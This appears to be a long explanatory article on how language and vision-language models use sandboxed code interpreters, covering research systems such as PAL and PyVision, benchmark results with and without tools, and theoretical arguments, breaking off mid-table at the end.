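# Code interpreters in language and vision-language models: what running code adds and what it risks

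## What is a code interpreter, and how does a model use one?

A code interpreter is a tool that lets a language model run programs. The model writes a program, usually in Python, a computer runs it, and whatever the program prints or draws goes back to the model, which can then write another program or give its answer. Without a code interpreter, the model has only text to work with. It can often name the right procedure immediately and still answer wrongly, as Yang, Wu and colleagues observed in *Self-Evolving Code-with-Image Reasoning* (2026), because being able to describe a procedure doesn't mean it can carry it out.

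People use code interpreters to analyse spreadsheets, draw charts, convert files, do mathematics and, increasingly, answer questions about images. A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. With an interpreter, it can write and run a program that enlarges a corner of a photograph or measures it pixel by pixel.

The programs run in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to keep code from reaching other systems, data or the network. The company that hosts the interpreter uses one because usually nobody has read the code before it runs. Sandboxes differ considerably in how many layers of isolation they have.

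### A short history

Researchers were running code written by language models before any company sold this as a product. Two versions of program-aided prompting, PAL and Program of Thoughts, appeared in 2022. The researchers asked the model for a short program and let a computer do the arithmetic, instead of asking the model to work through a sum in sentences. VisProg (2022) and ViperGPT (2023) applied the idea to images: the model wrote a program that called ready-made vision components such as object detectors. *PyVision* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces this visual approach to Neural Module Networks, a 2015 system that arranged predefined functions to answer a question about a picture.

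OpenAI announced a code interpreter for ChatGPT in March 2023. TechCrunch described a working Python interpreter in a firewalled sandbox, with disk space and file uploads, and Latent Space counted more than 330 preinstalled software libraries, including some for editing images and reading text in images. That July, OpenAI opened the tool to everyone on the $20-a-month plan (Pastis, *Wharton professor says ‘things that took me weeks to master in my PhD’ take ‘seconds’*, 2023). The next large step came with o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) presented as models that crop, enlarge and rotate a user's picture while reasoning (OpenAI has since withdrawn both from ChatGPT). Google followed in January 2026 with Agentic Vision, which Doshi (2026), in *Introducing Agentic Vision in Gemini 3 Flash*, describes as visual reasoning combined with code execution. OpenAI's *Code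 Interpreter* documentation lists cropping, zooming, rotating and reading individual pixels for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship.

### The loop, step by step

PyVision is a research system that gives existing models a Python interpreter, and Zhao and colleagues published its workings in full, which the companies have not done for their own products. Before the first step, the PyVision software loads the image into the interpreter. It also sends the model the question, the image, the image's width and height, and some rules for writing code. Then the loop begins:

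1. The model writes a block of code between two markers, so that the software can find it.
2. The interpreter runs the block in a separate process. If the block crashes, the session survives.
3. The interpreter returns the output, which may be printed text, a drawn image or an error message.
4. The software adds this output to the model's context, meaning all the text and images that the model takes in before it writes anything more.
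5. The model either writes another block or gives its final answer.

In one run, GPT-4.1 was asked what kind of shop a tiny advertising board in a large outdoor photograph belonged to. It guessed the board's coordinates and wrote a program to crop that area, but the crop showed a piece of walkway. A second guess produced a trellis and some plants. The third crop contained the board, the model read the word "yoga" on it, and the loop ended. No step needed much programming skill, and the run worked because the model could look at each result and correct the coordinates.

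Error messages go back to the model in the same way. According to OpenAI, a model whose code fails to run can keep rewriting and rerunning it until it succeeds. Success here means only that the program runs to the end, and its result may still be wrong. Builders differ on when the loop should stop. PyVision lets the model decide, while Yang and colleagues allow at most five steps and force an answer on the last one.

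### What persists between steps

The interpreter keeps its variables and files from one step to the next, so a program in step three can use an image that a program in step one cropped. In one of OpenAI's examples, the user's photograph of a notebook is in a folder, and o3 loads it from there, finds the writing upside down, and rotates and crops it. The variables and files are temporary. According to Real Python's *OpenAI Code Interpreter*, an OpenAI container, the sandbox that holds one session, expires after twenty minutes without activity.

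The model's context grows alongside the interpreter's memory, but the two hold different things. A variable may contain a million numbers, none of which appear in the context because the program printed only their average. The model receives only the results that its code prints or draws. This keeps the context short, but a mistake in an intermediate value can go unnoticed if the program never prints it.

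### One image in two forms

In this loop, the model's vision component processes the image and gives the model a general impression of its contents. The interpreter also holds a copy of the image as an array, a grid of numbers that a program can measure exactly.

A puzzle from Zhao and colleagues shows the difference an interpreter can make. The picture imitates the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which two equal circles look unequal because of the circles around them. Here the two central circles do differ in size, and a person sees it immediately. GPT-4.1 without tools answered that they were the same, apparently because it recalled the famous illusion. With the interpreter, the model first printed the dimensions of the image array, which had 852 rows, 1,380 columns and three colour values for each pixel, or about 3.5 million numbers. It sampled the colour at two points, one of which missed its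 circle and came back white. It then selected every orange pixel and measured the two resulting regions. One covered 124,805 pixels and the other 12,824, a ratio of nearly ten to one, and the model corrected its answer.

### A counting run from start to finish

A model can combine looking and measuring to count objects in a picture. In another PyVision run, the user supplied a drawing of nested black squares and asked how many there were.

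GPT-4.1's first program converted the drawing to shades of grey, chose a brightness threshold to separate dark pixels from light ones, and traced every boundary between the two. It printed the number of outlines, which was ten. The model then wrote that a thick line has an inner and an outer edge, so each square should produce two outlines, which would make five squares.

To check this, the model wrote a second program that measured the length of each outline, using the list of outlines still in memory from the first step. Sorted by size, the lengths fell into pairs: 4,557 and 4,457 pixels, then 3,185 and 3,085, and so on down to 807 and 705. The gap within each pair was close to 100 pixels, which is what lines of equal thickness would give. The five pairs meant there were five squares, and the model correctly answered five.

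Photographs are harder. When asked to count the buildings in a satellite image, PyVision wrote a similar program. It treated bright areas as buildings, grouped touching pixels into regions and discarded every region of 1,000 pixels or fewer. The model chose this cut-off itself and noted in a code comment that it might need adjusting. Such a program would miss a dark roof and could count a pale car park as a building, and the number it printed would not reveal either error.

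Doshi's example of counting the fingers on a hand uses code differently. Gemini identifies the fingers by looking, and its program draws a numbered box over each one. Doshi says these boxes give the model "pixel-perfect understanding", which seems too strong. They may well stop the model from losing its place as it counts, but it positions them using its own vision, so a finger it overlooks gets no box.

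### Fixed tools and free code

A fixed tool is a predefined operation that a model may call, such as cropping an image. The model chooses only the settings, such as the corners of the crop. Free code is any program the model chooses to write. VisProg and ViperGPT fall between the two because their models wrote programs, but those programs used a fixed set of vision components. Zhao and colleagues object that such a set limits the range of tasks, and that the components' errors limit performance. For example, if the object detector misses something, every program that relies on it will miss it too. PyVision supplies only Python and its general-purpose libraries.

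Writing code lets a model take steps that a fixed set of tools would probably not include. Given a spot-the-difference puzzle, GPT-4.1 split the picture down the middle and subtracted one half from the other to highlight the differences, though its final list still contained errors. Running such code also requires a sandbox that can contain anything a Python program might do, which is much more than a cropping tool can do.

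Models that can write any code often use it to recreate the fixed tools. On V*, a test that asks about small details in large photographs, cropping accounted for over 83% of the tools that PyVision wrote. Yang and colleagues likewise say that PyVision and several similar systems mostly write programs that crop, rotate or adjust contrast. We therefore can't infer much about what a model's code contributes to the answer from the fact that the model can write any program.

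### Code as evidence and code as answer

For that reason Yang and colleagues draw their main distinction by where the answer is produced. In what they and others call thinking with images, a tool returns evidence and the model answers in words. In what they call Code-with-Image, the output of the program is itself the answer. They write thinking with images as a formula in three parts. At each step the model picks an action:

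$$a_k \sim M(\cdot \mid h_{k-1})$$

The tool it picked then works on the image and returns a result:

$$o_k = T_{a_k}(I)$$

Once the last step is over, the model generates the answer:

$$\hat{y} \sim M(\cdot \mid h_K)$$

The formula for Code-with-Image also has three parts. The model begins each step by writing a program:

$$p_k \sim M(\cdot \mid h_{k-1})$$

The interpreter runs this program, with access to the image and to whatever earlier steps stored:

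$$(s_k, o_k) = E(p_k;\, s_{k-1}, I)$$

The answer is then simply the last output:

$$\hat{y} = o_K$$

Here $M$ is the model, $I$ is the image or images, $k$ is the number of the current step, and $K$ is the number of the last step. The history $h_{k-1}$ is everything in the exchange before step $k$, and $h_K$ is the complete history after the last step. The sign $\sim$ means that the model generates the item on its left by drawing from a probability distribution. The dot stands for any output the model could produce, and the vertical bar means "given". So $a_k \sim M(\cdot \mid h_{k-1})$ means that, given the history so far, the model generates an action $a_k$ by picking from a supplied list of tools. $T_{a_k}$ is the tool it picked, $o_k$ is what comes back, and $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer, right or wrong.

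In the formula for Code-with-Image, the model generates a program $p_k$ instead of an action. The sandboxed interpreter $E$ takes the program, the image and the stored state $s_{k-1}$ (the variables and arrays from earlier steps), and produces a new state $s_k$ and the printed or drawn output $o_k$.

The two formulas differ most in their last part. In thinking with images, the model generates $\hat{y}$ after taking in all the evidence, so it can still get the answer wrong even if every tool worked. In Code-with-Image, $\hat{y}$ equals $o_K$, the output of the last program, and the model only copies it out. Suppose someone has shifted all the pixels of a photograph sideways, with those pushed off one edge reappearing at the other. A viewer can see that something is wrong but can't tell whether the shift was 140 pixels or 143, whereas a program can try every possible shift and print the one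 that fits best.

The equals sign is a simplification, because nothing forces a model to copy the program's output faithfully. Yang and colleagues claim only that "most of" the final answers on their test come from the program. Many runs also mix the two arrangements. In the nested-squares run, the program printed ten, and the model then halved it to five in its text.

*Beyond NL2Code*, a survey of the field (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), makes the same distinction between "direct programmatic solving" and "tool-augmented visual reasoning". Its definition of direct solving also includes programs that call ready-made object detectors, so code can produce the answer while still relying on fixed tools.

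### How researchers test and train tool use

To find out what an interpreter adds, researchers give a model the same questions with and without one. Tool-free accuracy is the model's score without any tool, and tool-available accuracy is its score with a tool that it may use or ignore. Models differ in how often they use the tool, which matters when interpreting these scores. In the PyVision tests, Zhao and colleagues found that Claude 4.0 Sonnet wrote code more often than GPT-4.1 on every set of questions. The prompts also differed between the two conditions. The tool-free prompt was a few lines long, while the interpreter prompt told the model to plan extensively and reflect on each result, which might help by itself.

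PyVision relies on its prompt and leaves the model unchanged. Other developers train models to use tools through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems, an automatic procedure scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In outcome-only reinforcement learning, the score depends only on whether the final answer is correct. This makes scoring easier because nobody has to judge the intermediate steps. But a model that crops the wrong part of a photograph and guesses correctly gets the same score as one that crops the right part and reads the answer there.

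## What does running code add to reasoning in text?

Researchers first measured the value of an interpreter on problems without images, mostly school and competition mathematics. A language model can attempt these by writing out its working in text, step by step, which researchers call a chain of thought. Each step is another chance to make a mistake. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Program of Thoughts Prompting* that a model that gets 90% of additions right has less than a 1% chance of doing fifty without an error. If it gets 99% right, the chance is about 60%.

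An interpreter removes this problem. Python adds whole numbers exactly, however large they are, and the fiftieth addition is as reliable as the first. It can also run a test on thousands of cases after the model writes the test once. Code also provides an outside check on a guess. If the model's guess is 12, a program can put 12 back into the original equation and test whether the two sides match. The model could attempt the same check in text, but it might repeat the mistake that produced the guess.

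### A loop over 10,000 cases

*Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, 2025) reproduces a run on a competition problem about polygons. A polygon has $m$ sides of length $a$ and $n$ sides of length $b$, where $a$ and $b$ differ, and all its corners lie on a circle of radius $a+b$. The task is to count the pairs $(m, n)$, with both numbers at most 100, for which such a polygon can exist.

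The model began in text. Each side spans part of the circle, and the parts must add up to one full turn. Writing $r$ for $a/(a+b)$, this gives the equation

$$m \arcsin\left(\frac{r}{2}\right) + n \arcsin\left(\frac{1-r}{2}\right) = \pi$$

A polygon exists for a given pair if the equation has a solution $r$ between 0 and 1 other than $1/2$, where the two lengths would be equal. There is no convenient formula for $r$, so the model wrote a program to look for solutions. For each pair, the program subtracted $\pi$ from the left side and calculated the result near both ends of two ranges, 0 to 1/2 and 1/2 to 1. If the result changes sign across a range, it must equal zero somewhere in that range. Two nested loops repeated the test for all 10,000 pairs, and the program printed 940, the correct answer.

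The program took fewer than thirty lines. If the model had tested the pairs in writing and spent fifty tokens on each (a token is a word or a piece of one), it would have needed half a million tokens, about thirty times the limit that Lin and Xu set for a response. The loop was only part of the solution, because the model had to find the equation before it could test any pairs.

### PAL and Program of Thoughts

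The first experiments used a much simpler setup. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) gave Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, a few example questions, each solved with a short program. Codex then wrote a program for a new question, and Python ran it once. Codex did not receive the output, so it could not correct its mistakes. For comparison, the researchers gave the same model examples solved with a chain of thought.

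On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Codex solved 65.6% with a chain of thought and 72.0% with PAL. Gao and colleagues then made the questions harder by replacing one number in each with a random number of up to seven digits. The chain-of-thought score dropped to 23.1%, while PAL still reached 61.2%. They compared the written reasoning for both versions of 25 questions and found it nearly identical in 16. In most cases, then, the model still used the right steps with the larger numbers but got the arithmetic wrong.

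Chen, Ma and colleagues published almost the same method within weeks and tested it on eight sets of questions, three of them about company finances. Codex averaged 56.7% with a chain of thought and 68.9% when it wrote programs. The gains were largest on questions with numbers in the millions. On FinQA, one of the financial sets, the score rose from 40.4% to 64.5%. GPT-4 gained less on GSM8K, rising from 92.0% to 97.2%, because it already solved most of the questions in text, but it gained almost 16 points on FinQA.

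Chen, Ma and colleagues also tried using a calculator to correct the arithmetic in the chain of thought. This raised Codex's GSM8K score by only 2.3 points, compared with 8.5 for full programs. They blame the rigid way the calculator step worked, so we shouldn't read too much into the difference.

### Writing a program without running it

Gao and colleagues tested whether writing code, which forces a model to be precise, helps even when the code isn't run. Codex solved 72.0% of GSM8K problems when a Python interpreter ran its programs, but only 23.2% when it wrote similar programs and worked out the results itself.

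Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran a larger version of this test in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, with six models and 1,113 problems in arithmetic, sorting, graph search and similar areas. The models solved 17.2% of the problems in ordinary language and 17.4% when they wrote a program and traced its steps in text. When Python ran the same programs, the score was 48.8%. In a third of the cases, running the program gave the right answer and tracing it did not, while the reverse happened in 1.6%.

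This is strong evidence that the execution itself produces the gain, at least on problems with a known algorithm. The six models included Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini but none of the strongest available, and a stronger model would probably trace short programs more accurately. But the advantage of execution grew with problem size, so better tracing may only raise the size at which a model needs the interpreter.

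### Checking an answer with code

*Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter with Code-based Self-Verification* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI's Code Interpreter on MATH, a set of competition problems. It solved 69.7%, while the published score for GPT-4 without an interpreter was 42.2%. Those scores come from two versions of the model, so the researchers also compared different prompts on the newer one. Allowing a single block of code raised accuracy by 6.9 points over a prompt that banned code, and removing the limit raised it further. With several blocks, the model could try again after an error or an implausible result.

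Zhou and colleagues then told the model to verify each answer with code. If the check failed, the model revised its solution and checked again. Accuracy rose to 73.5%, with gains in all seven branches of mathematics, though geometry gained only 0.6 points. When they told the model to verify its answers in words instead of with an independent calculation, accuracy slipped to 69.3%.

The study is best known for a higher figure, 84.3%. The researchers reached it by generating sixteen solutions to each problem instead of one and taking a vote that gave more weight to solutions that had passed the code check. Most of the rise from 69.7% came after they introduced voting. The abstract presents the result as a rise from 53.9%, but that was the score of an earlier prompting method for GPT-4.

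### The theoretical argument

Lin and Xu try to prove that an interpreter lets a model reach new solutions, rather than just reach old ones more reliably. They give two arguments, one about guessing and one about length.

The argument about guessing starts with the complete record of a solution, including any tool output, which they call a trajectory. Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a model produces trajectory $y$ for question $x$. A trajectory counts as practically reachable if this probability is at least some small threshold $\varepsilon$:

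$$\text{supp}_\varepsilon(p) = \{\, y : p(y \mid x) \geq \varepsilon \,\}$$

Now suppose that the solution $y^*$ contains the output of a random oracle, an imaginary device that assigns a random string of $\ell$ binary digits to each input and always returns the same string for the same input. A model with access to the device simply asks for the string, while a model without it has to guess. The two probabilities are related by

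$$q_{\text{text}}(y^* \mid x) = p_{\text{tool}}(y^* \mid x) \cdot 2^{-\ell}$$

For long strings, the probability on the left falls below any reasonable threshold, so only the model with the tool can reach the solution. The proof is valid, but it depends on an output that no amount of reasoning could predict. A Python program's output can be predicted in principle, because a model can work out 17 × 24 in text and could follow any program step by step in the same way.

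The argument about length deals with that objection. Lin and Xu group trajectories that use the same underlying algorithm into a strategy, $[y]$. A model $M$ can carry out the strategy within a budget of $B$ tokens if at least one version of it is both possible and short enough:

$$[y] \in \text{supp}_B(M) \iff \exists\, y' \in [y] : M(y' \mid x) > 0 \text{ and } \text{cost}(y') \leq B$$

A program that loops over ten million numbers takes only a few dozen tokens to write. Working through the same loop in text takes at least one step per number, which is more than any model has room for. Whatever the token limit, a large enough problem will exceed it when worked out in text, while the program stays the same length. An interpreter therefore lets a model use strategies that it couldn't carry out in text alone.

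This proof assumes that text must list every step of the algorithm. This holds by definition, because a shortcut would count as a different strategy, so the theorem doesn't show that text can't solve the problem. The polygon question has such a shortcut. Near $r = 0$ the sign the program tested depends only on whether $n$ is above 6, near $r = 1$ only on whether $m$ is above 6, and at the midpoint only on whether $m + n$ is above 12. A mathematician who takes a little care over the borderline cases can count the 940 pairs by hand in about a page.

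The argument also counts tokens but not running time, and some searches would take any computer centuries. It assumes that a program for solving a large system of equations is short, which is true only if the numbers are already in a file. Otherwise the model has to type them in, and a table of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has a million entries. Finally, the argument requires only that the model has some probability above zero of writing the right program, so a model could meet that requirement and almost never write it.

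Lin and Xu's experiments are more informative about practice. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to use Python, and compared it with the original model working in text. On 512 hard competition problems, the trained model solved 51.3% at the first attempt and the text model 35.9%. With 256 attempts at each problem, the trained model solved 82.0% at least once and the text model 68.4%. Only the trained model solved 15.4% of the problems, and only the text model solved 1.8%. The trained model still led by roughly nine points on the problems that Lin and Xu graded as furthest from routine computation.

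The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the tool from that of the extra training, because the text model had neither. Lin and Xu cite earlier findings that this kind of training, applied to text alone, tends not to raise the share of problems a model can solve given hundreds of attempts. If so, the tool probably accounts for much of the difference. Testing a text model with the same training at 256 attempts would have settled whether it does.

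### Better answers with weaker reasoning

A correct answer from a program can come with a poor explanation. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, call this tool-induced myopia, where the model narrows its reasoning to what the tool can compute. For example, it checks the first thousand cases and treats the pattern as proved. The polygon run shows a mild form of this. The program would have missed any pair for which the result crossed zero twice within the same range, because the signs at the two ends would match. There are no such pairs, but the model accepted 940 without showing that.

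To measure the effect, the researchers collected 1,679 competition problems for which an automatic judge rated Python as useful but not sufficient. They ran seven commercial models on 1,000 of these problems, with and without a code interpreter. When a model answered a problem correctly both ways, GPT-5 compared the two solutions and picked the one with fewer reasoning errors.

| Model | Tool-free accuracy (%) | Tool-available accuracy (%) | Comparisons won by the solution with the tool (%) |
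|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 | 28.7 | 41.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 | 27.0 | 45.6 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 | 64.4 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 | 71.9 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 | 25.1 | 47.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 | 45.7 | 45.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 | 40.5 | 58.6 |

Average accuracy rose from 37.8% to 43.3%, but most of that gain came from o4-mini and Claude Opus 4. The other five models gained 1.3 points on average, and GPT-4.1-mini lost accuracy. These figures isolate the effect of the interpreter because the models had no other tool. A developer's score "with tools" may include web search as well as Python, so some of the improvement may come from finding answers online rather than from running code. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so the gains may be different for current models.

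There is modest evidence that the interpreter weakens reasoning. With it, solutions left out 48.8% of the steps in the reference solution, up from 46.2%, and a separate model that grades individual steps gave them lower marks. Errors of logic and unjustified assumptions became more common, though arithmetic errors became rarer. The two models that gained the most accuracy, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, won more of the comparisons with the tool than without it, although Fatahi Bayat and colleagues describe the decline as consistent. The researchers acknowledge that counting missing steps penalises valid solutions that take a different route from the reference.

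They also found that the gap in reasoning widened as models ran more programs. Harder problems probably lead models to run more programs, so the extra tool use may not be the cause. The researchers manually read a sample of the most suspicious solutions and judged that 54.3% showed the problem. That figure is not an estimate of how common the problem is overall, because the sample came from solutions their own measures had already flagged.

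A user who wants a number is better off with the interpreter in most of these cases, but one who wants a proof may get a numerical search that looks like a proof. Asking for the proof partly helps. A one-sentence instruction to treat code results only as hints improved GPT-4.1's reasoning but cut its accuracy from 27.0% to 25.1%. Training the model on pairs of better and worse solutions improved its reasoning further, and its accuracy was 27.6%.

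### Choosing between code and text

An interpreter helps a model only when the model calls it. Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning*, asked GPT-4o to multiply numbers of increasing length. It multiplied short numbers correctly in text and long ones correctly in code. It made errors on numbers of intermediate length, where it tended to calculate in text instead of running code. GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, got every multiplication right because it started using code at shorter lengths.

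Telling a model to use code doesn't reliably improve its answers. In the Game of 24, a player combines a few given numbers to make 24. A program can try every combination, and GPT-3.5 sometimes wrote one that did. GPT-4o-mini, given 1, 4, 6 and 12, wrote programs that each tested a single guess, so Python checked the arithmetic but did none of the searching. Prompts that demanded code made such programs more common, and scores were no better than with text and sometimes worse. In tests across 14 tasks and six models, no single method always chose correctly between code and text.

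Newer models call the interpreter far more readily. In Fatahi Bayat and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 used it on 73.7% of the problems and Claude Opus 4 on 99.8%. But running more code doesn't always improve accuracy. When Lin and Xu trained one version of their model to start coding earlier, it went from 1.3 to 3.3 rounds of code per problem with no measurable change in accuracy.

The model's reasoning around the code seems to matter more. In *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026) found that the stronger models they tested more often checked intermediate results, abandoned failed attempts and worked backwards from the goal. The researchers also made models think for longer before writing their final program, by inserting a word such as "wait" where the reasoning would have ended. This helped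 with mathematics, ordering and optimisation, but results were mixed for spatial, logical and search problems.

An interpreter can also replace some of the long written reasoning that developers now train models to produce. *Code-enabled language models can outperform reasoning models on diverse tasks* (2025) reports that models with an interpreter and no additional training matched or beat models trained for long reasoning, with a gain of up to 22.9% for a single model. This suggests that a short program could do some of the work those models learn through expensive training.

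## Does an interpreter help a model see more in an image?

On text problems, an interpreter mainly does calculations for the model. On image problems, it can also give the model a new image to look at. For example, a program can crop one corner of a photograph, enlarge it and send it back, and the model may then read a sign that it couldn't read before.

### Why models miss small details

Without tools, a vision-language model processes an image once, before it starts to answer. Its vision component divides the picture into a grid of small squares and turns each square into a list of numbers. The rest of the model works from those lists, not from the image file. If a distant street sign covers only one or two squares, the numbers may not be enough to tell its letters apart, and longer reasoning can't recover them. Doshi writes that a model that has missed a detail in this way is "forced to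 guess".

Models have a maximum image size, and software shrinks larger images to fit. For Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, All Things How gives the limit as 2,576 pixels on the longer side, or 3.75 million pixels in total. A 24-megapixel photograph would lose about 84% of its pixels, and 10-pixel-tall letters on a sign would shrink to about 4 pixels. If the interpreter has the original file, a program can crop out the sign at full resolution, with its letters still 10 pixels tall. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) calls this limit the resolution bottleneck and describes zooming as a way around it.

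### How a program gives the model a second look

Crop-and-zoom means cutting out part of an image and showing it to the model again, enlarged. Some models do this with a fixed tool. In the version that *Learning Where to Look* (2026) describes, the model marks a rectangle by giving the coordinates of its corners on a scale from 0 to 1,000. For an image $W$ pixels wide and $H$ pixels high, the software converts each corner $(x, y)$ to pixels:

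$$x_{\text{px}} = \frac{x}{1000} \cdot W \qquad y_{\text{px}} = \frac{y}{1000} \cdot H$$

The tool then cuts out the rectangle and returns it as a new image. It numbers the original 0 and the crops from 1, so the model can also crop an earlier crop. In a photograph 8,000 pixels wide, one step on the scale is 8 pixels, which is precise enough to crop most signs.

A model that can write its own code can put pixel coordinates into a short program that crops the image, then enlarges the crop, turns it upright or draws on it. Enlarging the crop spreads its existing detail over more squares of the vision component's grid, so the component produces more numbers to describe it. Enlarging adds no new detail, because the program can only calculate new pixels from the old ones.

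A program can also strengthen faint differences in brightness. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, GPT-4.1 had to choose which of four descriptions fitted a photograph of a retina. Its program increased the contrast in each colour and displayed the result. The model saw no blockage or bleeding, plotted the brightness values as a further check, and correctly answered that nothing was abnormal. The original photograph looked healthy too, so the extra contrast may not have changed the answer.

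### Searching for a small sign

The hard part is often finding where to crop. When GPT-4.1 searched for the yoga studio's advertising board, it started with only a rough visual estimate that the board stood near the middle of the photograph, to the right of a walkway. Its first crop was 400 pixels wide and 350 high, with its top-left corner 1,700 pixels from both the left and top edges of the photograph.

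When that crop missed, the model inferred that the board was higher and closer to the right edge, so it moved the next crop 900 pixels to the right and 500 up. The third crop was further left, a 300-by-300-pixel square starting 1,900 pixels across and 1,400 down. It contained the board, and the model could now read the studio's name, its slogan and the offer of a free week.

The bottom edge of the third crop was level with the top edge of the first, so the first guess had probably missed the board narrowly. The model then moved the crop much too far. A crop that misses gives few hints about where the target is, so the model has to rely on its rough impression of the whole picture.

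A model searching an image doesn't always recover from a mistake. *Thinking with Programming Vision* (Guo, Hong and colleagues, 2025) shows a run in which the paper's model, CodeVision, turned a photograph the right way up and correctly worked out roughly where the target was. But it wrote slightly wrong coordinates, so the crop landed just beside the target.

### Which tests measure this?

V*, also called V*Bench, has 191 questions about small details in high-resolution photographs. HR-Bench also tests small targets and has two versions, one with 4K images and one with 8K images. Models that crop well already do very well on V*. In a comparison Zhao and colleagues published in July 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 95.7%, which left little room for later models to improve.

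Other tests require more than zooming. *TIR-Bench* (2025) has 13 categories of tasks that need active tool use. According to *SkillRubric* (2026), which uses 200 of the tasks, they include enhancing images, undoing geometric changes, analysing pixels and solving visual puzzles. Yang and colleagues built a test in which there is nothing to zoom in on and a program has to compute the answer.

### Results with and without code

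Zhao and colleagues tested two models on six sets of questions, first without tools and then with PyVision. All scores are percentages.

| Test | What it asks about | GPT-4.1, tool-free | GPT-4.1 with PyVision | Claude 4.0 Sonnet, tool-free | Claude 4.0 Sonnet with PyVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* | Small details in photographs | 68.1 | 75.9 | 56.5 | 56.8 |
| VLMsAreBlind-mini | Simple shapes and lines | 67.1 | 69.7 | 48.1 | 79.2 |
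| VisualPuzzles | Logic puzzles in pictures | 44.9 | 47.4 | 42.7 | 51.0 |
| MathVista | Mathematics with images | 69.9 | 71.7 | 71.4 | 76.2 |
| MathVision-mini | Mathematics with images | 46.4 | 48.7 | 48.0 | 51.3 |
| MMMU | College subjects | 71.9 | 74.3 | 74.4 | 74.6 |

Every score rose, but most rose by less than five points. On V*, GPT-4.1 answered 15 more of the 191 questions correctly. Claude wrote code more often than GPT-4.1 but gained only 0.3 points, which is less than one question. With so few questions, a change of two or three points could easily be chance.

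Zhao and colleagues conclude that PyVision amplifies what a model already does well. GPT-4.1 was better at visual perception, so it gained more from cropping, while Claude was slightly better at abstract mathematics and gained more on those problems. Qwen2.5-VL-72B also fits this pattern. It gained 10.0 points on V*, a visual search benchmark where it started at 67.0%, but only 1.7 on MathVision-mini, a mathematics benchmark where it started at 18.4%.

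The largest gain in the table contradicts this explanation. Claude started 19 points behind GPT-4.1 on the simple shapes, then gained 31.1 points and overtook it. The gains probably depend more on what the program can do for the model. Python can count nested squares by tracing their outlines, even if the model doesn't see them clearly, but it can't find an advertising board in a street scene unless the model knows roughly where to crop.

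Comparing scores across papers is less reliable than comparing them within one paper. GPT-4o scores 73.9% on V* in Zhao and colleagues' table and 67.9% in Guo and colleagues'. That six-point difference is larger than most of the gains from PyVision.

### What developers report

Google claims a 5-10% "quality boost" across most vision benchmarks when Gemini 3 Flash can run code, but Doshi's announcement doesn't specify whether this means percentage points or relative change. For a model that starts at 70%, a gain of 5 to 10 points would give 75% to 80%, while a relative gain would give 73.5% to 77%. InfoQ (2026) repeats the figure as an improvement in accuracy without resolving the ambiguity. "Most" also implies that some benchmarks gained less or nothing. Doshi also reports that a customer that checks building plans improved its accuracy by 5% by letting the model inspect plans piece by piece.

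*Section 6*, an unofficial summary of the system card (test report) that Anthropic published with its Claude Mythos Preview model, gives scores for LAB-Bench FigQA, a set of questions about figures in biology papers. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 58.5% without tools to 75.1% with them, and the stronger Mythos Preview rose from 79.7% to 89.0%. Human experts scored 77.0%. The tools were a Python sandbox and a separate cropping tool, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from running code.

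The stronger model gained fewer points because it had fewer errors left to correct. With tools, Opus 4.6 made 40% fewer errors and Mythos Preview 46% fewer. On CharXiv, a test about charts in scientific papers, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 went from 80.5% to 89.9% with tools and the newer Mythos 5 from 88.9% to 93.5%, which is 48% and 41% fewer errors. On these two tests, tools removed about the same share of errors for the better models as for the weaker ones. The benefit may be different for Anthropic's newer models, the latest of which is Claude Fable 5.2, released in November according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

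### Is cropping necessary?

Guo and colleagues object that researchers have concentrated on cropping, which models often don't need. They say that it often adds only 2-5% on tests such as V* and HR-Bench, and that reinforcement learning without any tools can match those results. If so, when a model is trained with a cropping tool, its improvement may come from the training rather than the tool. The 10-point gain for Qwen2.5-VL-72B in PyVision is above that range, but the model had no special training there, so the gain doesn't show whether training without tools could match it.

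One proposal is to test models on images where a tool is harder to do without, such as sideways or mirrored photographs. In one test, models had to choose from five options how each of 200 images had been turned or flipped. People got every one right, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly. These changes also made text much harder for models to read. On OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.1% with the original images and 39.4% with mirrored ones.

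Being able to write code doesn't ensure that a model will correct a flipped or rotated image. The model Thyme edits images by writing Python, and a single line of Python can flip a picture back. Yet its OCRBench score fell from 86.3% to 13.3% when Guo and colleagues flipped the images top to bottom. A model has to detect a problem with an image before it can correct it. Doshi's January 2026 description of Gemini 3 Flash suggests the same difficulty, since the model zoomed in without being told to, but the user had to prompt it to rotate an image.

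Guo and colleagues built MVToolBench to test several operations together. Its questions ask about words, lines or paragraphs that are very small relative to the photograph. A single word covers less than 0.01% of the image, which is fewer than 1,200 pixels in a 12-megapixel photograph, or a strip of about 60 by 20. The model isn't told where the text is, and the image is turned or mirrored, so the model has to correct the orientation, find the text and crop it. The table gives scores in percent for two existing models, the versions Guo and colleagues trained from them, and Thyme.

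| Test | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | CodeVision-7B | Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | CodeVision-32B | Thyme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
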